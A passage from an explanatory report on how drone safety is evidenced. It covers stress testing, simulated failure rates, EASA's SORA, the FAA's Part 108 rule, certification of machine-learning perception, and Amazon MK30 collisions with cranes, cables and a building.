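The method can also miss a failure that the engineers didn't think of. If a software fault crashes one flight in 100,000 in ordinary conditions, it has about a 1% chance of appearing in the 900 remaining simulated flights. The engineers would most likely miss it and report 4 crashes per million flights when the true rate was 14.

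*Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning algorithm to search for the most likely way a system could fail. At each step of a simulated flight, the algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as a gust or an error in a position reading. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for choosing improbable disturbances. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to find near mid-air collisions in simulations of an ACAS X prototype.

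The penalty for improbable disturbances keeps the search realistic. For normally distributed noise, the likelihood of a sequence of errors is proportional to

e^(−½·Σz²)

where z is each error in standard deviations. In a ten-step sequence, one error of 5σ with no error in the other steps gives an exponent of −12.5. Ten errors of 1σ in the same direction give −5, which makes them about 1,800 times as likely. The algorithm therefore tends to find runs of small errors, like the slow drift that slips through an innovation gate, when they can cause a crash. It produces examples of failures, not a failure rate.

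*Automatic generation of obstacle courses* applies a similar idea to the drone's surroundings. A program places a few boxes on the route, simulates the flight and records how close the drone comes to them. It then moves or rotates a box, simulates the flight again and keeps the change if the drone passes closer. After many rounds, the layout may cause a collision.

Software-testing researchers have held competitions for such programs since 2024, using simulated drones that run PX4. The programs score points for finding varied obstacle layouts that make the drone crash or nearly crash. They have found such layouts for PX4's obstacle avoidance, which gives its developers specific failures to replay and fix. But if 50 of a program's 100 layouts cause crashes, the 50% measures how well the program searches. Converting it into a failure rate would require knowing how often similar layouts occur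 on real routes. The more than 5,000 challenging flights that Khatiri and colleagues analysed have the same limitation.

### What a simulated failure rate is worth

Rare failures depend on the largest sensor errors, which simulators are least likely to reproduce accurately. Suppose a drone hits a pole whenever it overestimates the distance by more than 2 m. If the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, a crash takes a 5σ error, and the simulated drone hits about 1 pole in 3.5 million. If the real standard deviation is 0.5 m, a crash takes a 4σ error, and the real drone hits about 1 in 32,000. Underestimating the standard deviation by a fifth therefore makes the simulated crash rate about 110 times too low.

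Errors that come in runs can distort the estimate even more. Missed frames cluster, just as a monitor's false alarms do. If a detector misses 1% of frames and each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of missing any particular three frames in a row is about 1 in 120. If the misses were independent, it would be one in a million. A simulator that matched the 1% miss rate but treated misses as independent would therefore underestimate the chance of this run by a factor of 8,100.

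The simplest way to check a simulator against a real flight is to give the simulated drone the same commands and wind, then compare the two paths. In 2023, Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella rebuilt recorded flights in a simulator and then altered the obstacles. This keeps the tests close to something a real drone has done, but it doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for the altered flights.

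A stricter check compares the sensor errors themselves, including how large the worst ones are and how long they last. The developers of Swift, the racing drone, went further and added measured errors to their simulator. But any such comparison has the 3/T problem again. A hundred hours of recordings can confirm the everyday errors but will probably not contain one that occurs once in 10,000 hours.

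Engineers can also check a simulator by having it predict how often the drone will fail on a difficult course, then flying that course for real. If the simulator predicts a 20% failure rate, 50 real flights should produce roughly 5 to 16 failures. If 25 flights fail, something is wrong with the simulator. If ten fail, the simulator has passed one test at a failure rate of 20%, but that does little to show that it can accurately predict a failure rate of one in a million.

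A simulated failure rate is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a drone than for estimating how often either would fail in real flight. If both versions face the same simulated errors and one crashes ten times as often, that is good evidence that it is less safe, as long as the errors left out of the simulation wouldn't affect the other version more.

### How SORA gets by with fewer test hours

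European regulators set a safety target that any drone company would struggle to demonstrate by flight testing alone. Their method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. It covers flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't require full aircraft certification. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 and left version 2.0 in force.

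EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who aren't involved in the flight. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep their aircraft apart themselves, and one per billion where air traffic control does. EASA chose these figures so that drones would pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aviation does.

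SORA avoids the need for 3 million test hours by splitting the target for people on the ground into two factors:

deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × deaths per loss of control

A drone flown over empty fields can crash more often and still meet the same target, because its crashes rarely kill anyone. Under JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), the operator first finds a *ground risk class* from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, then lowers it if, for example, a parachute softens the impact. An *air risk class* reflects how often the drone is likely to meet other aircraft. Together, the two classes determine one of six Specific Assurance and Integrity Levels (SAIL). A higher level allows fewer losses of control and requires stronger evidence for up to 17 safety objectives, which cover topics including design, maintenance, training and bad weather.

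In a consultation comment published by EASA, the commenter calculates that SORA implies one death per 1,000 losses of control at SAIL III and one per 10 at SAIL V. To stay at one death per million hours, a drone could therefore lose control once in 1,000 hours at SAIL III but only once in 100,000 hours at SAIL V.

The UK CAA's test hours follow the 3/T rule exactly. The limits in the last column come from applying the rule to the hours.

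| SAIL | Flight hours required without a failure | Upper bound on the loss-of-control rate |
|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 1 in 10 hours |
| II | 300 | 1 in 100 hours |
| III | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| IV | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours |

EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) also sets a nominal 3,000 hours of flight testing for SAIL III. If the requirement kept rising tenfold with each level, SAIL V would take 300,000 hours and SAIL VI 3 million, so flight testing becomes impractical at the levels where a crash is most likely to kill someone.

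The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the second factor being right. A delivery drone descends towards an address where the customer may be standing, so the average number of people in the district could understate the danger. The test hours also have to include the conditions that cause failures, because three thousand hours in daylight provide little evidence of whether a detector can find people at dusk.

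*Containment* protects the people next to the planned flight area. Its technical requirements get stricter across three levels: low, medium and high. The level depends on the drone, its SAIL, how many people live nearby and whether an outdoor crowd is within 1 km. A drone that inspects crops beside a stadium might therefore pose little risk to people below it but still need strong containment during a match. A virtual boundary that relies only on satellite positions would be weak protection, since a drone receiving spoofed signals can cross it while still calculating a position inside it.

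SORA also has gaps. Version 2.5 doesn't assess collisions between two drones. A calculation for one drone isn't enough for a display of a thousand, as the loss of 89 drones in Sydney shows. For such displays, EASA recommends that operators look for failures with a shared cause and adapt the method with the regulator's help.

### Part 108 in the United States

The FAA still approves many long-distance drone flights through individual waivers. Its proposed Part 108 rule would replace these waivers with general requirements for flights beyond the operator's sight. As of 3 December 2026, the FAA had not published the final rule.

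The FAA's Part 108 rule is late. Congress gave the agency until September 2024 to propose it, and the proposal was published on 7 August 2025, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A presidential order signed two months earlier required a final rule within 240 days of the proposal's publication. DLA Piper (2025), in *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, put that deadline at 2 April 2026. The FAA missed it, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July. Congress's deadline for the final rule is 7 December. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its contents weren't yet public, so only the proposal's terms are known.

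Under the proposal, operators would have to train their staff, keep detailed records and protect their systems against cyberattack. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet technical standards accepted by the FAA, instead of going through the certification process for crewed aircraft. How much such a declaration proves about a drone's perception would depend mostly on those standards.

Unmanned Airspace reports that the two most disputed points both concern other aircraft. The first is right of way. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. In principle this makes the drone's task easier, but a pilot can't give way to a small drone without seeing it, and the drone's cameras may not detect the pilot's aircraft either,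 especially if it is below the horizon.

The second question is which drones must be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast a signal. The FAA proposed requiring this ability in higher-risk areas. In January 2026, it reopened right of way and electronic broadcasting for comment. According to Ryan, a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

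### Why learned software needs different evidence

SORA and Part 108 apply to drones as a whole. Aviation also has detailed standards for software, but these assume that engineers write down what the software should do and trace each requirement to lines of code. This is hard to apply to a neural network because its weights are learned in training, not written by engineers. Testers of ordinary software also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network passes through all the neurons, so a single image can achieve 100% coverage.

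EASA has responded with what it calls *learning assurance*. Developers must document where their training data came from, check the labels, and test the network on separate data that represents real operations. They must also show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained, because a small onboard computer may run a simplified copy.

Tests must also cover the whole operational design domain. Stefani (2026) notes that EASA's guidance requires applicants to demonstrate the domain's "completeness." This is difficult because the conditions combine in so many ways. A domain with six conditions, such as light, rain and height, and five levels of each has 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Showing at 95% confidence that a detector fails in fewer than 5% of cases takes 59 tests without a failure for each combination, or more than 920,000 tests in all. Even then, a 5% failure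 rate is a poor standard for finding people, and the tests would not cover factors outside the six conditions, such as whether people are carrying umbrellas.

### Generalisation bounds as evidence, 2020–2021

Mathematical bounds on a network's performance might reduce the amount of testing needed. A *generalisation bound*, such as a PAC-Bayes bound, limits how much worse a network can perform on new data than on the data used to train or test it. EASA explored such bounds with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft, in two projects that produced reports in 2020 and 2021.

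The simplest bound uses test images that played no part in training. If a network gets a share ê of n independent images wrong, then with probability 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

ê + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 images and δ at 1%, the second term is 1.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 230 million images. If a network makes no errors on the 10,000 images, the 3/T rule gives a tighter limit of 3 in 10,000, but that still allows about 11 errors an hour for a drone that processes 36,000 images an hour.

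Other bounds use the training data and add a penalty for the network's complexity. In the classic versions, the penalty grows roughly with √(d/n), where d measures how many different patterns the network could fit and n is the number of training images. If d is 10 million and n is a million, √(d/n) is √10, or more than 3. A bound that large is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The projects didn't settle how an applicant could meet this requirement. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* reports that the agency used some of their findings in its first draft guidance, in April 2021. EASA's later guidance still calls for measurable generalisation bounds, and the agency then funded another project, MLEAP, which looked for practical ways to provide them. MLEAP also studied whether data are representative and networks are robust (EASA, 2024).

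EASA and Daedalean's second report, *CoDANN II*, examined a camera system that detects other aircraft. Its safety assessment goes well beyond an average error rate, also covering out-of-distribution inputs, uncertainty and the combination of a network with a conventional tracking filter. This makes sense for a drone because a filter can keep track of an aircraft through one missed frame, so a bound on errors per image is only a starting point for estimating how often the drone loses track.

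### EASA's rules and the joint standard in 2026

EASA's requirements for machine learning are still mostly guidance and proposals. In response to the EU's AI Act, the agency proposed its first detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

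EASA's guidance has started to address autonomous aircraft directly. Earlier editions dealt with AI that assists people or works alongside them. A draft published in June 2026 adds "advanced automation," in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train drones such as Swift. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

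SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked together on machine learning since 2019. Their joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, would give developers one process that both the FAA and EASA could accept. It would apply to aircraft with and without a crew.

Progress on the standard has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from one ballot and a publication target of June 2026. By late October, *WG-114*, the web page of EUROCAE's AI working group, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

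The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a network on labelled examples and then freeze it. A person detector trained this way could qualify, but a racing policy trained by reinforcement learning or software that keeps learning in flight could not. EUROCAE plans a study of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

The edition also goes no higher than level C on aviation's scale of development assurance, which runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. EASA has said that it will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B. If a network is the only thing preventing a drone from descending onto a person, it may well belong at one of those levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA won't lower the level merely because the network is part of a larger system.

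The FAA's first agreed method for a neural network covers a system far removed from an autonomous drone. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, proposed a small network that suggests a cruising altitude to an airline pilot. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the suggestion.

### Process, flight records and their critics

Regulators disagree about how far a good development process can replace evidence about the finished network. EASA's approach starts with general requirements for the process. The FAA works from individual applications and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, worries that the joint standard focuses too much on development and too little on the network that flies. The FAA wants applicants to measure that network's expected error, their confidence in it, and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

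The FAA's concern seems justified. A careful process can't show how often the trained network will miss a person, because two teams could follow the same steps and produce detectors with very different recall. It can still reveal that the training data contain no images taken at dusk, which no number of daytime flights would do.

Operators cite their flight records as evidence of safety, and regulators use them too. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports that the first phase of the BEYOND programme logged more than 70,000 flights, about 48,000 of them beyond the operator's sight, and that the data helped shape the FAA's new rule. These flights involve glare, wires and maintenance mistakes, which simulators tend to leave out.

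Even so, 48,000 flights without a certain kind of accident would only put an upper limit of about 1 in 16,000 flights on its rate. That limit would apply to the programme's mix of drones and places, not to any one model in a new town. Flight records also capture accidents more reliably than near misses. A detector's failure to spot a person may go unnoticed if the person happens to step aside.

Some critics accept neither kind of evidence for software that people can't inspect. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-related uses if nobody can follow how they reach decisions. Pilots have a professional interest in limiting automation, but the objection has some merit for learned perception. A network may pass every test by relying on a cue, such as the colour of the pavements,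 that is different in the next town.

Inspecting a network wouldn't be enough on its own to prove a drone safe. Developers can map the pixels that most influenced a detection and check that they belong to the person and not to the pavement. This can expose a detector that has learned to rely on the wrong features. But each map explains only one image, and a detector that relies on the right pixels there can still miss a person in fog.

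## How often do delivery drones crash, and what do they fail to see?

Amazon's public figures are too vague for outsiders to calculate how often its delivery drones crash. But four incidents involving five of its MK30 drones in ordinary service suggest which obstacles they have trouble avoiding. Two drones hit the same crane in Arizona in October 2025. One caught a cable in Texas a month later, another hit an apartment building in Texas in February 2026, and another hit a cable in Michigan in November 2026. There are no reports of serious injuries, although BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) says one person in Arizona needed to be checked for smoke inhalation.

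### Tolleson: a crane that went up after the morning check

NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the US accident investigator's records, gives this timeline for 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, near Phoenix.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew carries out its morning rooftop scan and finds no obstructions |
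| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the boom |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the boom |

The crew's next scan was due around midday, so the information Amazon used to plan its flights didn't include the crane. If crews check at 7:00 and 12:00, an obstacle that goes up at a random time in between stands for an average of two and a half hours before the next check. More frequent checks would reduce this delay but not eliminate it.

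Amazon finished its own review within a day. FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reports that the company was confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them." Amazon added visual inspections for cranes and planned to resume deliveries in Arizona two days after the collisions.

That explains why the crane wasn't on the map, but not why two drones flew into it in calm, clear daylight with 10 miles of visibility. According to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*, Amazon says the MK30 has a "best-in-class perception system to detect and avoid obstacles." Either that system was meant to detect a crane at cruising speed and failed twice, or it wasn't and the drones depended on two inspections a day. Both would be issues with the technology.

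The flight data don't show whether the drones failed to detect the crane or detected it too late. The first drone was still at its planned height of about 61 m when its data stopped, 46 m short of the crane. At the MK30's cruising speed of 30 m/s, it would have covered that distance in about 1.5 seconds. With the braking assumed earlier, it would have needed about 99 m to stop.

The second drone dropped from 61 to 18 m in its last four seconds and lost contact 49 m beyond the crane, according to NTSB Reports. It may have hit the boom and then fallen, or it may have started diving before reaching it. Both are possible because a drone at cruising speed covers 120 m in four seconds.

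The second collision is harder to excuse than the first, because more than seven minutes passed between the end of the first drone's data and the second drone's departure. The published record doesn't show when Amazon's staff learned of the first crash, but a rule against launching along a route where a drone has just disappeared would have kept the second one on the ground. According to FLYING, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. This was a common-cause failure, since the same plan sent both drones towards the same crane.

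Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* says the NTSB opened a Class 3 investigation, which is meant to find the underlying cause. In August 2026, NTSB Reports still listed both cases as factual reports, without a probable cause.

### Two cables above back gardens

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone dropped off a package in Waco, Texas, and caught a propeller on an overhead internet cable as it climbed away. The FAA has said only that the drone "struck a wire line" and that the agency is investigating. In The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*, Amazon said "This was not a crash" and that the drone then made a "safe contingent landing," its term for an automatic emergency landing.

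The Independent says the video shows the drone's motors shutting down, while FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025) describes a slow descent. The drone would have dropped quickly with all six motors off, so some were probably still running.

A year and two days later, another drone delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, then rose into a fibre-optic cable as the customer, Jim Brennan, watched. It lost a propeller, wobbled and came down on a neighbour's garage. According to the FAA's preliminary notice, quoted by Mint, the drone became entangled in power lines. Infobae reports that the electricity company had to disconnect a line and that recovering the drone took about three hours.

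Amazon said the drone "landed on a resident's garage," but it had lost a propeller and hit the roof hard enough to lift shingles. The FAA hasn't published a cause. The NTSB was undecided about investigating at first, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) says that both agencies are now investigating.

Nobody has said whether either cable was on Amazon's map. Both were probably missing, since a planner would normally choose another drop point if a cable were mapped there. Michael Healander of Airspace Link gave a similar explanation in WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, saying that some places aren't mapped well enough at low altitude. He also suggested more detection on the aircraft itself. He isn't an investigator, and his company coordinates drone traffic, including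 Amazon's.

The software probably never detected the cables, or no sensor covered the space above the drone. Late detection is less likely. If an MK30 climbs at 3 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², it stops within 1.8 m, so detecting a cable from 2 m away would have been enough. Amazon says the MK30 can navigate around clotheslines missing from satellite images, and a fibre cable is similar to a clothesline.

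Poor light can't explain both collisions. The one in Michigan happened about half an hour before sunset, but the one in Texas was at 12:45 pm.

Both drones had already come down past the cable without touching it, and they would probably have missed it again if they had climbed back along the same path. Wind or a position error may have shifted them by a metre or two, which could have been enough to put them underneath it. This is a guess, because the flight tracks aren't public. If it is right, a simple partial remedy would be for the drone to record its descent and stay inside that column of air on the way up.

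### Richardson: a building that was hard to miss

On 4 February 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, and fell within a few feet of a pavement. Amazon gave no cause at first (FOX Business, *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building*). A month later, an Amazon manager told the city council that the building's size had interfered with the drone's GPS (Magill, 2026, *Amazon Prime Air Adjusts Course After Richardson Setbacks*). City manager Don Magner said that the drone had delivered into a small open area and had apparently struck the gutter on its way up.

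The two explanations are compatible. Satellite positions are less accurate beside tall walls, and a small courtyard leaves little room for error. If a drone has 5 m of clearance from a wall, and its position error towards the wall follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, it would touch the wall about once in 2,300 visits. If reflections doubled the standard deviation to 3 m, it would do so about once in 21 visits.

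Even so, a wrong GPS position shouldn't be enough to cause a collision. An apartment building fills a large part of any camera image, and Amazon says the drone can avoid much smaller objects. Either the drone wasn't checking the space beside it as it climbed, or its software gave the GPS position more weight than the camera images, but Amazon hasn't said which. The FAA investigated, but Magner was still waiting for its report when he spoke to Magill, and no official cause has been made public.

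Amazon stopped delivering to larger apartment buildings in the city and promised that its engineers would work on the original problem. The restriction in effect narrowed the drones' operational design domain. It is a sensible first step, but it protects only places where someone has already recognised the danger.

### Why wires and cranes are hard to detect

An object of width w at distance z covers about

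f·w/z

pixels in a camera image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The table uses a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Distance | Cable, 1 cm thick | Strut of a crane's lattice, 5 cm | Whole boom, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.1 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 20 m | 0.5 pixels | 2.5 pixels | 50 pixels |
| 5 m | 2 pixels | 10 pixels | 200 pixels |

Software can detect a cable only half a pixel wide, because the cable slightly darkens a whole line of pixels. Averaging 400 pixels along that line reduces random noise by a factor of 20. This works best against a plain sky, because trees and roofs vary from pixel to pixel and contain many straight edges. Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it, which makes the cable even thinner. A drone directly below a cable should see it most easily, if the drone has a camera pointing up.

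Lidar can miss a thin horizontal cable that falls between its scan lines. If the lines are 2 degrees apart, the gap between them is 35 cm at a distance of 10 m. If each beam is 3 cm wide there, a cable 1 cm thick lies in the path of a beam only about 11% of the time. Even when a beam hits the cable directly, the cable reflects less than half of it, so the return is weak. A vertical cable is easier to detect because it crosses every scan line. The drone's movement also helps, since the lines fall in different places on the next scan.

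Cranes are big enough to detect, but a drone at cruising speed has to detect them from about 100 m away to stop in time. The crane at Tolleson was also hard to see against its background. Its operator estimated the top of the boom at 197 ft (60 m), roughly the drones' own height, so almost all of the crane appeared below the horizon, against the ground. The camera system that Ellis and Jennings tested missed every aircraft below the horizon. Amazon uses a different system, but the difficulty of picking out an object against a cluttered background is the same.

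Maps are unreliable for both cables and cranes. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, a 1 cm cable covers a thirtieth of a pixel's width, and an internet company can string a new cable to a house at any time. A mobile crane may stand in one place for only a few hours. US rules generally require builders to notify the FAA of cranes taller than 200 ft, so shorter ones may not appear on any official list.

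### What the flight totals can show

According to WXYZ, Amazon says it now makes almost 6,000 deliveries a day and has made hundreds of thousands so far in 2026. These figures aren't enough to calculate a crash rate, because "hundreds of thousands" could mean 200,000 or 900,000. The total can't be worked out from the current daily figure either, because the service has been growing.

The number of crashes is just as uncertain. WXYZ's sources say the emergency in Huntington Woods wasn't the first in Michigan for Amazon's drone service, but Amazon hasn't confirmed this. BGR counts at least eight crashes in 13 months around 2021, but that was well before Amazon's MK30 drone entered service.

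Local figures can also mislead by exaggerating the risk. Amazon had reportedly made more than 15,000 deliveries in Richardson by April 2026, with one known crash. Dividing crashes by deliveries would overstate the risk if reporters looked at Richardson because of the crash. If 100 towns each had 15,000 deliveries and only one crash occurred among them, the town with the crash would have a rate of 1 in 15,000, while the true rate for the fleet would be 1 in 1.5 million.

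The fleet could gather evidence quickly. At an assumed ten minutes per delivery, its 6,000 daily deliveries take 1,000 flight hours. The last column applies the 3/T rule to a kind of failure that hasn't happened in that time.

| Period without the failure | Flight hours | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 1 year | 365,000 | 1 in 122,000 hours |
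| 8.2 years | 3 million | 1 in 1 million hours |

The table doesn't apply to cable collisions, because the fleet has already had some. It could apply to an event such as a drone killing a bystander, as long as no software update changes the risk in the meantime.

Growth would speed this up. Amazon wants to deliver 500 million packages a year by drone by the end of 2030. At ten minutes each, that is about 83 million flight hours a year, so the fleet would log 3 million hours in 13 days. But accidents would multiply too. EASA's limit of one death on the ground per million flight hours doesn't apply to American operators, but a fleet of that size performing exactly at the limit would kill about 83 people a year, compared with one person every two or three years at today's volume.

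Wing and Zipline, which deliver for Walmart, had together completed more than 2 million deliveries worldwide by November 2025, according to FLYING. This is a larger record than Amazon's, but it includes no count of crashes or flight hours. If each delivery took ten minutes, 2 million would take about 333,000 hours. Zipline also flies to rural hospitals, which can take several times as long, so the total could be much higher.

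The aircraft also face different obstacles. Wing's drones and Zipline's newer ones lower the package on a line, whereas the MK30 comes down to 4 m. Staying higher should prevent many collisions like the two with cables, although the line can snag. A fair comparison would need each company's number of flights, flight hours and unplanned contacts with objects, with contacts defined the same way.

### Crashes that better vision wouldn't prevent

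Some drones crash because a part fails. On 1 June 2026, a police drone weighing more than 7 kg fell about 116 m onto a residential road in Nottinghamshire, England, while a pilot was using it to search for suspects. UKNIP (2026) reports that the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the crash to a motor arm that folded in flight after its locking collar came loose. The police checklist didn't tell pilots to check the collars before every flight.

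The drone detected the problem and warned the pilot to land, but the propulsion fault followed nine seconds later. To land in that time, the drone would have had to descend at an average of 13 m/s. The AAIB had investigated three similar crashes of the same model in 2021, so the remedy was a better checklist, which the police force has since introduced.

All four of Amazon's known incidents involved an obstacle, which shows that the MK30 can fail to detect obstacles. They don't show how much this contributes to its failures, or whether perception causes most delivery drone crashes, because the sample is unrepresentative. A collision next to a house is more likely to be witnessed than a motor failure over a field.

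### What never gets reported

The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report incidents that involve a serious injury or more than $500 of property damage, not counting the drone, so a crash that destroys only the drone may not have to be reported. Amazon says it reported the Waco collision. The NTSB called it a "non-action event" and didn't investigate, so no independent public report will explain why the drone didn't detect the cable unless the FAA publishes one.

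Errors that cause no damage are even less likely to be counted. Gunn (2026) reports in *Amazon drone drops package in swimming pool* that a drone dropped a Texas customer's package into her pool in August 2026. The cause isn't public, but it may have been a position error or a failure to recognise water. Either could have more serious consequences at another address.

Near misses are probably the biggest gap in the crash data. If, for example, a drone hits one in every 50 cables it fails to detect, the two known cable strikes would mean that drones had failed to detect a cable about 100 times, with no damage to report in 98 of those cases. Amazon could measure how often its software fails to detect a cable by checking recorded flights to addresses where it knows there is one.
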